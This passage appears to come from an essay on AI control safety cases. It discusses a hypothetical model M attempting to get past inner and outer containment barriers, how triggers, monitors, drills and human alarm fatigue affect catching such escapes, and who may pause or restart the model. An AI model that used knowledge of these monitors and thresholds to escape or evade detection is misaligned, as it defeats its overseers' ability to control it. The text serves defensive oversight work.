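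METR's employee-like access, which began in October, could shorten the delay. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It expects them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions, which does not amount to authority to stop a run. Reviewers also need a definite claim to examine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety claims before companies make structured claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Unlike a general assurance that risk is low, A1 would meet her objection, because a single outgoing connection would falsify it.

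Unlike a reviewer, a regulator can legally compel a company to act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a model's risk, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. But regulators see a company's network logs only if they ask for them, and their procedures take far longer than 30 minutes. They are better placed to check afterwards whether a company followed its own triggers for reopening the safety case, and to penalise it if it did not.

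M's developer could therefore set different rules for suspending and reinstating A1. Any engineer, or an outside reviewer with access to the logs, could suspend A1, and M would stop. Only someone outside the test team could reinstate it, and only after an outside reviewer had seen the evidence. This makes M easy to stop and slow to restart, which is right if a mistaken pause does much less harm than an escape. One overcautious person could also interrupt the work, so the developer would need to record who suspended A1 and why.

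### False alarms, cost and delay

Sensitive triggers detect problems early but also fire when nothing is wrong. For example, if the claim is that the inner barrier stops 99.9 percent of M's attempts, and M makes 500 attempts, the developer has to decide how many must reach the outer barrier before reopening the claim.

| Attempts that must get through to fire the trigger | Chance of a false alarm if the claim is true | Chance of noticing if the barrier stops only 99% |
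|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 56% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent. A threshold of three looks like a good compromise except at the outer barrier, where a single successful attempt is an escape.

A developer can decide whether to pause after an alarm by comparing the cost of a pause, *C*, with the cost of an escape, *H*. If a pause would prevent the escape, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds *C*/*H*. For example, if a day's pause costs $20,000 and an escape would cost $5 million, the developer should pause whenever that chance exceeds 0.4 percent. Pausing for every alarm would therefore be justified even if 99 in 100 were false.

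That calculation leaves out how people react. Staff who have dealt with 99 false alarms are likely to examine the next alarm less carefully, as users did when Anthropic's coding agent kept asking for permission. The 30-minute rule helps because staff can dismiss an obvious false alarm quickly. Automatic checks that use little compute can also handle most events before a person sees them. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that run on every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough detectors that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

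A company that pauses can lose more than computing time. OpenAI reports that the new security requirements have been very expensive and have delayed its frontier research. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors, and its managers will then feel pressure to raise the thresholds. Changes to the trigger table should therefore need the same approval as a restart, and nobody should be able to make them while an alarm is open.

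### Evidence that triggers work

So far there is little evidence that any of these triggers prevents harm. RobotCorp's plan includes a useful test of its shutdown procedure. The company would set off a real alarm, then record how long the agent took to stop, whether staff had found and quarantined all of its code, and how often the alarm fired when nothing was wrong. M's developer could run this test as a drill by planting a record of an outgoing connection in the log without warning the on-call staff. The staff would pass only if somebody stopped M and marked A1 as unsupported. If they passed all of 20 drills, the developer could be 95 percent confident that they would pass at least 86 percent of similar ones.

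Drills do not show whether the table contains the right triggers, but researchers could test this by giving staff at other companies the signals OpenAI received between May and July, with names removed and harmless alerts from the same weeks mixed in. One group would use a trigger table and the other its ordinary procedures. If the group with the table stopped the agents before 8 July much more often than the other group, without stopping many harmless runs, that would be good evidence for the table. The people who write the table should not have read the incident reports, or they will include the events they already know about.

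The most informative data would come from recording, for each real failure, whether a trigger had fired beforehand, how long before, and what staff did about it. The developer or an outside body could keep this record. If triggers usually fired and people overrode them, companies should change who has the authority to restart. If most failures came without any trigger firing, changing who has that authority would not help, and developers would need to watch for different signs or rely less on A1.
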